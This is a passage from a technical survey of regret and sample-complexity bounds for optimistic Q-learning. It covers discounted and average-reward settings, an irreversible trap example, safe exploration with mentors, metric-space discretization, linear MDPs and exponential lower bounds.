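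The algorithm of Dong and colleagues starts every entry at $1/(1-\gamma)$ and uses the update and learning rate of UCB-H, with $\gamma$ in front of the next state's value. At the $n$-th visit the bonus is

$$b_n=\frac{4\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{H\ln\big(SA(n+1)(n+2)/p\big)}{n}}.$$

With no episodes to set $H$, the designer chooses it. Dong and colleagues choose it so that $\gamma^H=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is a small fraction of $\varepsilon$. After an error has passed back $H$ times, discounting has removed nearly all its weight, and the learning rate has inflated it by a factor of less than $e$.

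With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, their formulas give an $H$ of about 125. For 10 states, 5 actions and $p=0.01$, the first bonus is about 2,000, though no value exceeds 10. While every estimate is still at its initial value of 10, the next state contributes 9 to each target, so the first estimate to fall below 10 can do so only once its bonus is below 1. That takes about 17 million visits to that state-action pair.

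The proof of optimism now runs forward in time, from the initial values, which are upper bounds, to each later estimate in turn.

Controlling the overestimates is harder. In the episodic proof, the errors at one step of an episode come from errors at the next step in earlier episodes. Without episodes, the earlier visits to a state-action pair are scattered through the run. Dong and colleagues therefore bound the total overestimate over any set of $C$ steps, however scattered, by about $\sqrt{SAC/(1-\gamma)^5}$, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Applying the counting argument behind the logarithmic regret bounds for episodic problems to this bound gives at most about $SA/(x^2(1-\gamma)^5)$ steps on which the learner takes an action with a gap of at least $x$.

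A policy can be $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal because of many small mistakes, about $1/(1-\gamma)$ of them with a gap of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ each. Substituting this gap for $x$ gives the theorem's bound on the sample complexity of exploration:

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^7}\Big).$$

The corresponding bound for delayed Q-learning is $\tilde O\big(SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)\big)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is $10^7SA/\varepsilon^2$ for UCB Q-learning and $10^8SA/\varepsilon^4$ for delayed Q-learning. With 10 states, 5 actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 50 billion mistakes against 50 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of the difference comes from the algorithm rather than a loose proof, because Dong and colleagues construct a problem on which delayed Q-learning makes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ mistakes. The lower bound for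 all algorithms is of order $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, or 5 million in this example, so UCB Q-learning's upper bound is still 10,000 times larger.

### Regret from wherever the learner is

Counting mistakes ignores their size, so a step that loses slightly more than $\varepsilon$ counts the same as one that loses everything. If we assume that each mistake loses as much as possible, the bound of Dong and colleagues implies a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

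Xiang Ji and Gen Li (2023) bound the regret directly in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*. They define it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[V^*(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is now the fixed policy that the learner is using at step $t$. Every step begins a new comparison from the learner's current state. If an action leads to a place from which the learner can't return, the sum includes the discounted loss at the steps leading up to the mistake. After that, the best policy has to start from the bad place too.

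Q-SlowSwitch-Adv freezes its reference values early, a technique taken from episodic Q-learning. It also changes its policy rarely, because a sudden change can send the learner off course and no reset brings it back. The learner acts on an old copy of its estimates and keeps a running total, for each state-action pair, of how far the current estimate has moved from its saved value. When one of these totals exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, the learner refreshes the copy. A schedule based on visit counts, like those used for episodic problems, would wait longer and longer between changes and could leave a bad policy in use.

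The regret is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^8}\Big),$$

and the first term matches the lower bound. No earlier model-free algorithm had achieved this for discounted problems. The burn-in is $SA/(1-\gamma)^{13}$ steps, or $5\times10^{14}$ in the example with 10 states and 5 actions. For the model-based UCBVI-γ it is $S^3A^2/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is only 250 million. At $\gamma=0.9$, Q-SlowSwitch-Adv has the shorter burn-in only if $S^2A$ exceeds a billion, which takes more than 14,000 states with 5 actions.

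*Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) studies discounted Q-learning without a bonus. One version picks actions at random but increasingly favors those with high estimates. Its regret bound depends on the gaps between action values and is close to linear when the gaps are small. Another version mixes in uniformly random actions at a decreasing rate, and its regret bound is close to $T^{9/10}$ regardless of the gaps.

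Over a billion steps, $T^{9/10}$ is about 126 million and $\sqrt T$ is about 32,000. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the version without a bonus performs that much worse. The analysis also assumes that the learner keeps returning to every state, whatever its current estimates are.

### Average reward without a discount

Discounting gives almost no weight to rewards in the distant future, so it is a poor fit for a system that should run well for years. The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step. If $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the regret is $\sum_t(\rho^*-r_t)$.

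Total reward now grows without limit, so $V^*$ has to measure something else. It becomes a relative value, the extra total reward from starting in one state instead of another, and satisfies

$$\rho^*+V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}V^*(s')\Big].$$

The difference between the largest and smallest relative values is the *span*, written $\mathrm{sp}$. It is never larger than the diameter $D$.

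With a discount, each application of the Bellman equation multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$, a property called *contraction*. With $\gamma=1$, this guarantee disappears. For example, if two states each have one action, which always leads to the other state and gives zero reward, their true relative values are equal. But if the estimates start at 10 and 0, applying the equation changes them to 0 and 10, and applying it again changes them back, so the error never shrinks.

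Low regret also requires an assumption about which states the learner can reach. An MDP is *weakly communicating* if, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, some policy leads from any state to any other. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) adapted UCB Q-learning to this class by introducing an artificial discount factor $\gamma=1-1/H$. The algorithm is close to that of Dong and colleagues, but its bonus is proportional to the span, which the learner must know or bound in advance.

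The artificial discount creates a trade-off. Over $T$ steps it adds up to $\mathrm{sp}\cdot T/H$ to the regret, because the learner solves a slightly different problem. The regret from learning is about $\mathrm{sp}\sqrt{HSAT}$, which grows with $H$. The two are equal at $H=(T/SA)^{1/3}$, which gives

$$\tilde O\big(\mathrm{sp}\,(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big).$$

With 10 states, 5 actions and a billion steps, $H$ is about 271, and the discounting error and the learning term are each about 3.7 million times the span. Reducing the discounting error to order $\sqrt T$ would require an $H$ of about 32,000, which would increase the learning term to 40 million times the span.

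Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs*, achieved $\sqrt T$ regret by assuming that the learner has access to an increasingly accurate estimate of $\rho^*$. Zhang and Xie removed that assumption. Their algorithm, UCB-AVG, keeps the artificial discount but sets $H$ to order $\sqrt T$ or more. Discounted values can then be very large, but the values of any two states differ by at most twice the span. UCB-AVG estimates these differences directly and uses them to keep the noise small. Its regret is $\tilde O(S^5A^2\,\mathrm{sp}\sqrt T)$, and it too requires knowledge of the span.

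The factor $S^5A^2$ is 2.5 million in the example. The bound falls below that of Wei and colleagues only when $T$ exceeds $S^{28}A^{10}$, or about $10^{35}$ steps. The better rate settles a theoretical question, but it doesn't improve the guarantee for any feasible run.

### Averaging over several steps

Agrawal and Agrawal (2024), in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, obtained $\sqrt T$ regret with an algorithm much closer to ordinary Q-learning. They assume that there is one state the learner reaches within an expected $H$ steps from anywhere, whatever policy it follows. The learner must know $H$ but not which state this is.

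In a queue, for example, the state is the number of waiting jobs, and with suitable service times the queue empties regularly under any admission policy. Earlier work often assumed a bound on the time to reach *every* state, but that assumption fails here because a cautious policy may never let the queue grow very long.

The frequent state makes it possible to recover contraction by averaging. Write $Lv$ for the result of applying the Bellman equation once to a table $v$, without subtracting $\rho^*$. Agrawal and Agrawal replace $L$ with

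$$\bar Lv=\frac1H\big(Lv+L^2v+\dots+L^Hv\big).$$

In the two-state example with $H=2$, the estimates 10 and 0 become 0 and 10 after one application and 10 and 0 after two. Averaging these two results gives 5 and 5, so one round removes the error. In general, if the learner reaches the frequent state within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, each round multiplies the span of the error by at most $1-q/H$.

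The learner doesn't know $L$, so it estimates the $H$ terms with $H$ linked tables, much like the tables for the steps of an episode. After each move, it updates the entry for the current state and action in every table. To choose an action, it picks a table at random and takes the action with the highest value in that table, so that it explores the best actions according to each table.

The regret is $\tilde O(H^5S\sqrt{AT}+H^8S^2A)$. An episodic problem satisfies the assumption because it returns to the start every $H$ steps, but its state must include the step number. This raises the leading term to $H^6S\sqrt{AT}$, which is about 30,000 times the UCB-H bound when $H=S=10$.

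Model-based methods have much stronger regret guarantees than Q-learning in the average-reward setting. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) introduced FOCUS, a UCB algorithm with regret $\tilde O(\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\,SAT})$, optimal up to logarithms. FOCUS sets $\gamma=1-1/T$, stores a model, and at each update applies the estimated Bellman equation until the values stop changing, whereas Q-learning applies the equation once per observed transition.

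The version of FOCUS that doesn't know the span has a burn-in of $\mathrm{sp}^2S^3A$ steps, which is 500,000 with a span of 10 in the usual example. For PMEVI-DT, the only earlier algorithm that was both optimal and practical to compute, the burn-in formula gives about $10^{64}$ steps. Zamir and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have lower-order terms smaller than $\mathrm{sp}^2SA$ without knowing the span.

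The last column below gives the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, before each bound drops below $T$, the most that any learner can lose. It uses $S=10$, $A=5$, and sets both the span and $H$ to 10.

| Algorithm | Assumption about the problem | Leading term of regret | Steps before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | weakly communicating | $\mathrm{sp}(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 50,000 |
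| Zhang and Xie | weakly communicating | $S^5A^2\,\mathrm{sp}\sqrt T$ | $6\times10^{14}$ |
| Agrawal and Agrawal | one state recurs under every policy | $H^5S\sqrt{AT}$ | $5\times10^{12}$ |
| FOCUS (model-based, span unknown) | weakly communicating | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}\,SAT}$ | at most 500,000 |

### A trap in three states

All the average-reward results assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Suppose instead that a learner starts at home, where staying gives a reward of 0.8 per step. Leaving gives no reward and leads to a corridor. From the corridor, the learner can return home or enter a pit, which gives no reward and has no exit. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy is to stay at home forever, which is worth 8.

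Suppose the learner has optimistic initial values of 10, a learning rate of 1 and no bonuses, as in the deterministic combination lock, and that it breaks ties by choosing to stay and to go back.

| Step | State | Action | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | stay | 10 | 9.80 |
| 2 | home | leave | 10 | 9.00 |
| 3 | corridor | go back | 10 | 8.82 |
| 4–9 | home | stay | 9.80 | 8.96 |
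| 10 | home | leave | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 11 | corridor | go on | 10 | 9.00 |

The learner enters the pit at step 11 because going on is the only action it has never tried. The same behaviour found the reward quickly on the combination lock, but each failure there lasted only one episode. UCB bonuses only delay the fall into the pit, because the estimate for staying eventually drops below 9, while the estimate for leaving can't do so until the learner has tried going on.

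If staying gave a reward of 0.95 instead, it would be worth 9.5. After the same first three steps, the learner would never leave home again, because even the best imaginable outcome of leaving would be worth only 9. An optimistic learner enters an untried trap when the best imaginable outcome is worth more than what it already has.

The learner earns 5.6 in total before it falls. Over a million steps, it loses about 800,000 compared with staying at home. But its sample complexity of exploration, with $\varepsilon=1$, is only 11. In the pit every policy is worth zero, so the learner's policy is optimal from step 12 onwards. The discounted regret that Ji and Li use is at most 88, since each of the first 11 steps adds at most 8 and later steps add nothing.

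Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise such measures on these grounds in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* and consider them unsuitable for high-stakes uses. Driving well after a crash can't make up for it. Zamir and colleagues use and defend a similar measure. Comparing policies along the learner's own path makes a guarantee possible without assumptions about which states are reachable. In weakly communicating problems, a bound of this kind also yields an optimal bound on average-reward regret. Both points are correct, so drawing any conclusion about total reward from a discounted regret bound requires a separate argument that mistakes are reversible.

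Other strategies can fail too. In a second problem, going on from the corridor leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. A learner can't distinguish the two problems until it goes on. It loses 0.2 per step in the second problem if it never goes on, and 0.8 per step in the first if it does. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of problems, with the safe and fatal actions swapped, to show that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

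### Exploring agents and destruction

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a broader result about agents in any environment that a computer could simulate, including environments with hidden or changing rules. The result concerns *asymptotic optimality*, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The strong version requires the agent's policy to become as good as the best policy from its current position, with probability 1 in every such environment. This is a weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible from inside the pit.

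The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

The proof shows that the agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it tries some course of action 50 times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps recurring. A second environment could be identical until the 51st try, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it never makes the 51st try and is not optimal in the second. But if each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.00004.

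The theorem doesn't cover UCB Q-learning, which assumes a finite MDP with fixed probabilities and may abandon an action once the action's upper bound is low enough. Fixed probabilities rule out an environment that changes after the 51st try. The three-state example is a more relevant warning for a tabular learner. The word "incapacitated" can also mislead. Cohen and colleagues note in a footnote that the word doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, even though such a program satisfies the theorem.

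The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky action gives 0 either for ever or until some unknown time, after which it always gives 1. A Bayesian agent with $\gamma=0.9$ has good reason to try the risky action at the start, when it assigns a probability of 1/4 to the action already giving 1. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will ever give 1 is then about 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most 0.455 in average reward per step, which is less than 0.5, so the agent does better to stop. It may miss a reward that arrives later, but that can be a reasonable sacrifice in a dangerous environment.

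Another reply is to let someone else do the risky exploration. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choice. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. Kosoy proves a regret bound for finite MDPs with an adviser who never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. Leaving out large factors that depend on the number of candidate environments, if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10,000, the regret is of order 1,000 out of a possible 10,000, and the learner asks for help of order ten times.

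Plaut and colleagues extend such guarantees to infinitely many states by assuming that the right action in one state is informative about similar states. Both the regret relative to the mentor and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than $T$. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, this term is about 32,000 when $n = 1$ and 530,000 when $n = 10$.

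## Large and continuous state spaces

The regret bound for UCB-H grows with the square root of the number of states, and the algorithm has to return to a state many times before its bonuses there shrink. A robot arm with six joints has $10^{12}$ states even if the algorithm measures each joint's position only to a hundredth of its range, so it will almost never see the same state twice.

In a new state, every action still has the initial estimate $H$, so UCB-H chooses among them without any information. It then updates one entry of the table with the largest possible bonus, $c\sqrt{H^3\iota}$, and never returns to that entry. The update also passes no useful information to earlier steps, because the next state is new too and its estimated value is still $H$. With at least as many states as episodes, the regret bound $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$ is at least $K\sqrt{H^5A}$. For $H=10$ and $A=5$, that is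 more than 700 per episode, although the regret in an episode cannot exceed 10.

A better bonus alone can't fix this, because the lower bound of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ applies to every algorithm. The learner has to use data from one state to estimate values in others, which requires an assumption about how states are related.

### Nearby states with similar values

Song and Sun (2019), in *Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, assume that the learner knows a distance $D$ between state-action pairs and that close pairs have similar optimal values:

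$$|Q_h^*(s,a)-Q_h^*(s',a')|\le D\big((s,a),(s',a')\big).$$

This property is called *Lipschitz continuity*. Their algorithm lays out a grid of $N$ points so that every pair is within $\epsilon$ of some point, and then runs UCB-H on the grid. Each visit updates the estimate and the count of the nearest grid point, so a count now covers a whole neighbourhood. The regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^4NT\iota}+\epsilon T.$$

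The first term is the UCB-H bound with $N$ in place of $SA$. The second is the cost of treating different pairs as if they were the same. A finer grid lowers the second term and raises the first. In $d$ dimensions, $N$ is about $\epsilon^{-d}$, and choosing $\epsilon=T^{-1/(d+2)}$ gives

$$\tilde O\big(H^2T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}\big).$$

Here $d$ is the total number of state and action dimensions. Ignoring the factor $H^2$, the average regret per step is $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes $10^{d+2}$ steps. That is 10,000 steps with one state variable and one action variable, and $10^{14}$ for the robot arm, which has six joint angles and six motor commands. No algorithm can improve the exponent in general, because bandits with Lipschitz rewards have a matching lower bound.

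The assumption can also hold but be too weak to be much use. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2019) allows a constant $L$ in front of the distance and shows how it depends on the problem. If a small change in a state-action pair can move the next state by twice as much, the paper's formula for $L$ roughly doubles with every remaining step. Over ten steps, $L$ reaches 1,023 times the constant for the rewards. The theorem still applies, but the assumption then ensures similar values only for pairs that are extremely close.

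### Splitting cells where the data are

A uniform grid spends as many points on useless actions as on good ones. The algorithm of Sinclair and colleagues starts with a single cell that covers all states and actions, and refines it as data arrive:

1. Among the cells that contain the current state with some action, pick the one with the highest estimate, and take an action from that cell.
2. Update the cell's estimate as in UCB-H, with a bonus that also covers the differences in value within a cell.
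3. If the cell's count $n$ has reached $1/r^2$, where $r$ is its radius as a fraction of the whole space, split it into cells of half the radius. The new cells inherit its estimate and count.

The condition in line 3 is the same as $1/\sqrt n\le r$. The left side is the bonus without its constants, and the right side is the cell's width. While the cell has few visits, noise is the larger error and more samples reduce it. Once the noise is below the cell's width, the larger error comes from lumping different pairs together, which more samples can't reduce. (With the constants from the theorem, the bonus at the moment of splitting is still hundreds of times the width when $H=10$. The rule gets the rate right, not the actual balance.)

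Inherited estimates contain samples from pairs that are now in other cells, and the bonus also covers the error from these samples. At the $i$-th visit the cell's radius was at most $1/\sqrt i$, so the values in it differed by at most $2L/\sqrt i$. The learning-rate property that limits the accumulated bonuses in UCB-H also limits the weighted average of these errors to at most $4L/\sqrt n$, which is the term that the bonus adds.

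Suppose that state and action are each a number between 0 and 1, and the learner keeps returning to one point. The cells around it split after 1, 4, 16 and 64 visits. The cells around that point then have sides of 1/16, and there are only 13 cells in total, whereas a uniform grid with cells that small has 256.

The adaptive algorithm's worst-case regret is $\tilde O(H^{5/2}K^{(d+1)/(d+2)})$, with the same exponent as for the fixed grid. Its advantage appears on easier problems. In one test, an ambulance chooses where to wait on a line and is penalized only for relocating, so the best policy is to stay put. The good state-action pairs lie on the diagonal where the action equals the state, and the algorithm made small cells there and left the rest coarse. In another test, an agent searches a line for an oil deposit. The adaptive algorithm found a good policy in fewer episodes than the fixed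 grid and with far fewer cells. Both problems had only two dimensions and five steps per episode.

*Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) proved this advantage. For a variant of the same algorithm, the regret grows like $K^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$, where the *zooming dimension* $z$ measures only the region of nearly optimal state-action pairs. In the ambulance problem, the pairs that lose at most $r$ form a strip around the diagonal, which about $1/r$ cells of width $r$ can cover. So $z$ is 1, while $d$ is 2, and using $z$ in place of $d$ lowers the rate over a million episodes from about 32,000 to 10,000. The improvement comes from ignoring bad actions, but the learner still needs cells for every state it may reach, so high-dimensional state spaces remain difficult.

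Storing a model doesn't avoid this problem. According to *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024), a model-based algorithm with adaptive cells has regret of order $H^{3/2}K^{1-1/(z+d_S)}$, where $d_S$ is the dimension of the state space. The exponent of $H$ is smaller than for Q-learning, but the exponent of $K$ is larger when $d_S > 2$.

Deterministic problems are somewhat easier, because one visit to a cell reveals everything that can be learned at that resolution. The regret is then of order $HK^{d/(d+1)}$, which Sinclair and colleagues credit to the algorithm in *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019). That paper also argues that the relevant dimension is often small even for images, since the frames of a video game lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. This helps only if states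 that are close under the chosen distance have similar values. Two frames that differ in a few pixels can have very different values if the character holds a key in one but not the other.

### Linear features

Another way to share information is to describe each state-action pair by a list of $d$ known numbers, its *features* $\phi(s,a)$. In a *linear MDP*, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

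$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$. We can picture $d$ fixed distributions over next states, with an action's features giving the proportions in which it mixes them. There can be infinitely many states, and $\mu_h$ can be arbitrarily complicated.

Because the transitions are linear, the expected next value $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$ for any function $V$, even one that is far from linear. This includes the learner's own inflated value estimates.

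Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, built the algorithm LSVI-UCB on this fact. (Chi Jin and Michael Jordan had also been among the authors of the UCB-H paper.) Before each episode, it works backwards from step $H$ and fits a weight vector $w_h$ by least squares to all past transitions at that step, with $r+V_{h+1}(s')$ as the target. The estimate is

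$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\;w_h^\top\phi(s,a)+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\Big\},\qquad \Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature vector from the $i$-th past episode at step $h$. The learner then plays the episode greedily.

The square root is the standard error of a regression. Leave out $\lambda$ and let $\xi_i$ be the noise in the $i$-th target. The error of the fitted value at $\phi$ is

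$$\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\xi_i,$$

a weighted sum of the noise terms with weights $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i$. The squares of the weights add up to $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\big(\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top\big)\Lambda^{-1}\phi=\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$. As in UCB-H, the noise is proportional to the square root of this sum.

To recover a table, give every state-action pair its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal and its entries are the visit counts plus $\lambda$, so the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+\lambda}$. With general features, $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ acts as an effective number of visits. Suppose the learner has 100 samples with features $(1,0)$ and 4 with $(0,1)$. An action with features $(0.6,0.8)$ that it has never tried has

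$$\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi=\frac{0.36}{100}+\frac{0.64}{4}\approx0.16,$$

so the learner already knows as much about it as if it had tried it about six times.

### Why LSVI-UCB refits

In a table, an update to one entry leaves the others unchanged, but with features, every estimate depends on the same weights. An incremental update that lowers the estimate for an action with features $(1,0)$ by 5 also lowers the estimate for one with features $(0.6,0.8)$ by 3, whether or not the second estimate was too high, and can push it below its true value. There is also no single visit count from which to set a learning rate, because the data may cover one direction in feature space well and another hardly at all.

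Refitting avoids both problems. The regression determines how much each sample counts for each action, and recomputing the targets with the current $V_{h+1}$ removes old values. However, $V_{h+1}$ now depends on the same data as the regression, as it does in UCBVI. The proof therefore makes the confidence bound hold for every value function the algorithm could produce. Such a function has about $d^2$ parameters, which raises $\beta$ from order $H\sqrt d$ to order $dH$.

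The bonuses then add up much as they do in a table, except that the sum of $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, which is about $d$ per step of the episode up to a logarithm, replaces the sum of $1/n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses over $K$ episodes and $H$ steps come to at most about

$$H\cdot dH\cdot\sqrt{dK}=\sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, LSVI-UCB has regret $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{d^3H^3T})$, which does not depend on the number of states $S$ or actions $A$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 20 features and $H=10$ this bound falls below the trivial limit of $T$ only after 8 million steps. The bound is weak in the tabular case, where $d=SA$. With 10 states, 5 actions and $H=10$, it is about 16 times the bound for UCB-H, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

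LSVI-UCB also needs considerable memory and computation. It stores the features of all actions in every state it has visited, so its memory grows with $T$, and each refit goes through all past episodes. Jin and colleagues point out that it can be called model-free in the sense that it never estimates the transition probabilities. But it isn't really Q-learning, because it doesn't keep a small table of running averages.

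Real problems are at best approximately linear. If the transition probabilities and rewards are within $\zeta$ of linear ones, the regret bound gains a term of order $\zeta dHT$, whose contribution per step does not shrink as $T$ grows. With $d=20$ features and $H=10$, an error of $\zeta=0.01$ adds about 2 per step to the bound, which is twice the largest possible reward per step. The guarantee is therefore informative only if $\zeta$ is well below 0.005.

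### The current rates for linear MDPs

Two papers use variance-dependent bonuses to reach the optimal rate of $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^2H^2T})$, which is smaller than the LSVI-UCB bound by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, or about 14 in the example. The first version of one, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), constructed its optimistic values incorrectly, which invalidated the theorem. The corrected version uses the fix from the other, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), whose algorithm is LSVI-UCB++.

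To reduce computation, LSVI-UCB++ recomputes its estimates only when the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ has doubled for some $h$, a multidimensional version of waiting until a visit count has doubled. It does this about $dH$ times, up to a logarithmic factor, however long the run. Total computation is then of order $d^4H^3AK$ instead of $d^2AHK^2$, which is an improvement after about 40,000 episodes when $d=20$ and $H=10$.

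*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (February 2026) proved that the regret of LSVI-UCB++ grows only as a power of $\log K$ when every wrong action has a gap of at least $\Delta_{\min}$. In its experiments on random linear MDPs of four sizes, LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than LSVI-UCB and a third algorithm, and its regret late in the runs fell as the smallest gap rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The experiments used $\beta = dH$ for LSVI-UCB and $\beta = \sqrt d$ for LSVI-UCB++. These values aren't directly comparable because the two algorithms weight their samples differently, but smaller bonuses may explain part of the difference in regret between them.

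### When only the optimal values are linear

The linear MDP assumption is strong. A weaker assumption is that $Q_h^*(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h^*$ for some unknown $\theta_h^*$, which leaves the learner only $d$ numbers to find for each step. Whether this is enough for sample-efficient learning was an open problem for some time.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that it isn't. Any method that guarantees a policy within 9/128 of optimal on every problem of this kind needs, on some of them, a number of samples of order

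$$\min\big(e^{\Omega(d)},\,2^H\big).$$

This holds even with a simulator. In the hard problems, one action is best in every state, but the learner must find it among exponentially many others with nearly orthogonal features. At the last step, the best action is better by only an exponentially small amount, which is masked by the randomness of the rewards. The difference multiplies with each step back towards the start, so that choosing the wrong first action lowers the value by at least 1/4.

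Requiring the best action to be better than every other action by a constant margin in every state makes the problem tractable with a simulator. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) showed in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that this requirement isn't enough for a learner that has to reach states by acting. Their example has $m$ ordinary states, $m$ actions and a terminal state. One secret action $a^*$ is the best choice in every ordinary state except its own, and the margin is always at least 1/24. Any action other than $a^*$ ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least 1/2.

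An agent can learn about $a^*$ in only two ways. It can take $a^*$, which means guessing one action out of $m$, or it can still be in an ordinary state at the last step, where the rewards depend on $a^*$. With $H=20$, the second happens in fewer than one in 500,000 episodes. A simulator makes the problem easy, because about $d$ samples of last-step rewards are enough to solve for $\theta^*$.

The number of actions contributes to the difficulty. In this construction, $m$ is about $e^{d/288}$, so hiding $a^*$ among a million actions takes about 4,000 features. But with a simulator, an exponential lower bound holds even when the number of actions is only of order $\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/2})$, as Weisz and Szepesvári (2021) proved in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, both terms in the minimum equal 10.

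These theorems rule out an algorithm whose sample requirement is polynomial in $d$ and $H$ on *every* problem with linear $Q^*$. Efficient learning is still possible in several cases. When the number of actions is fixed and the optimal state values are linear, a planner called TensorPlan needs only polynomially many simulator queries. When the horizon is short, least squares with a simulator is practical because it needs about $d^{H+1}$ samples, up to other factors. In fully deterministic problems, an earlier algorithm by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy acts suboptimally at most $d$ times. Wang and colleagues add two positive results that combine clear gaps with restrictions on the randomness.

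Optimism works in linear MDPs because the average of the learner's value estimates over next states is linear in the features, even when those estimates are too high. Regression can therefore fit these averages. When only $Q^*$ is linear, a linear fit is guaranteed only with the true optimal values, which the learner doesn't have.

### Why neural networks lose their optimism

A neural network can estimate Q-values without hand-designed features or distances. The usual starting point is the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which replaces the table with a network and trains it towards Q-learning targets on randomly sampled past transitions. None of the theorems above covers DQN, and two parts of UCB-H have no obvious equivalent in it.

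*Pseudo-counts*, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, replace the visit count with the output of a model that estimates how often the learner has seen similar states. A method that needs less computation maps each state to a short code by hashing and counts how often each code occurs. The agent then receives an additional reward of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. Song and Sun present their grid algorithm as a theoretical justification for this kind of counting. This justification applies only if the codes group state-action pairs with similar values, which hashing doesn't ensure.

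The other missing part is the initial value $H$. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) explains why setting a network's initial output high is not a substitute. Training on a few states changes the output everywhere, so the estimates for untried actions soon drop by an unpredictable amount. In practice, networks start with outputs near zero, which is the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative.

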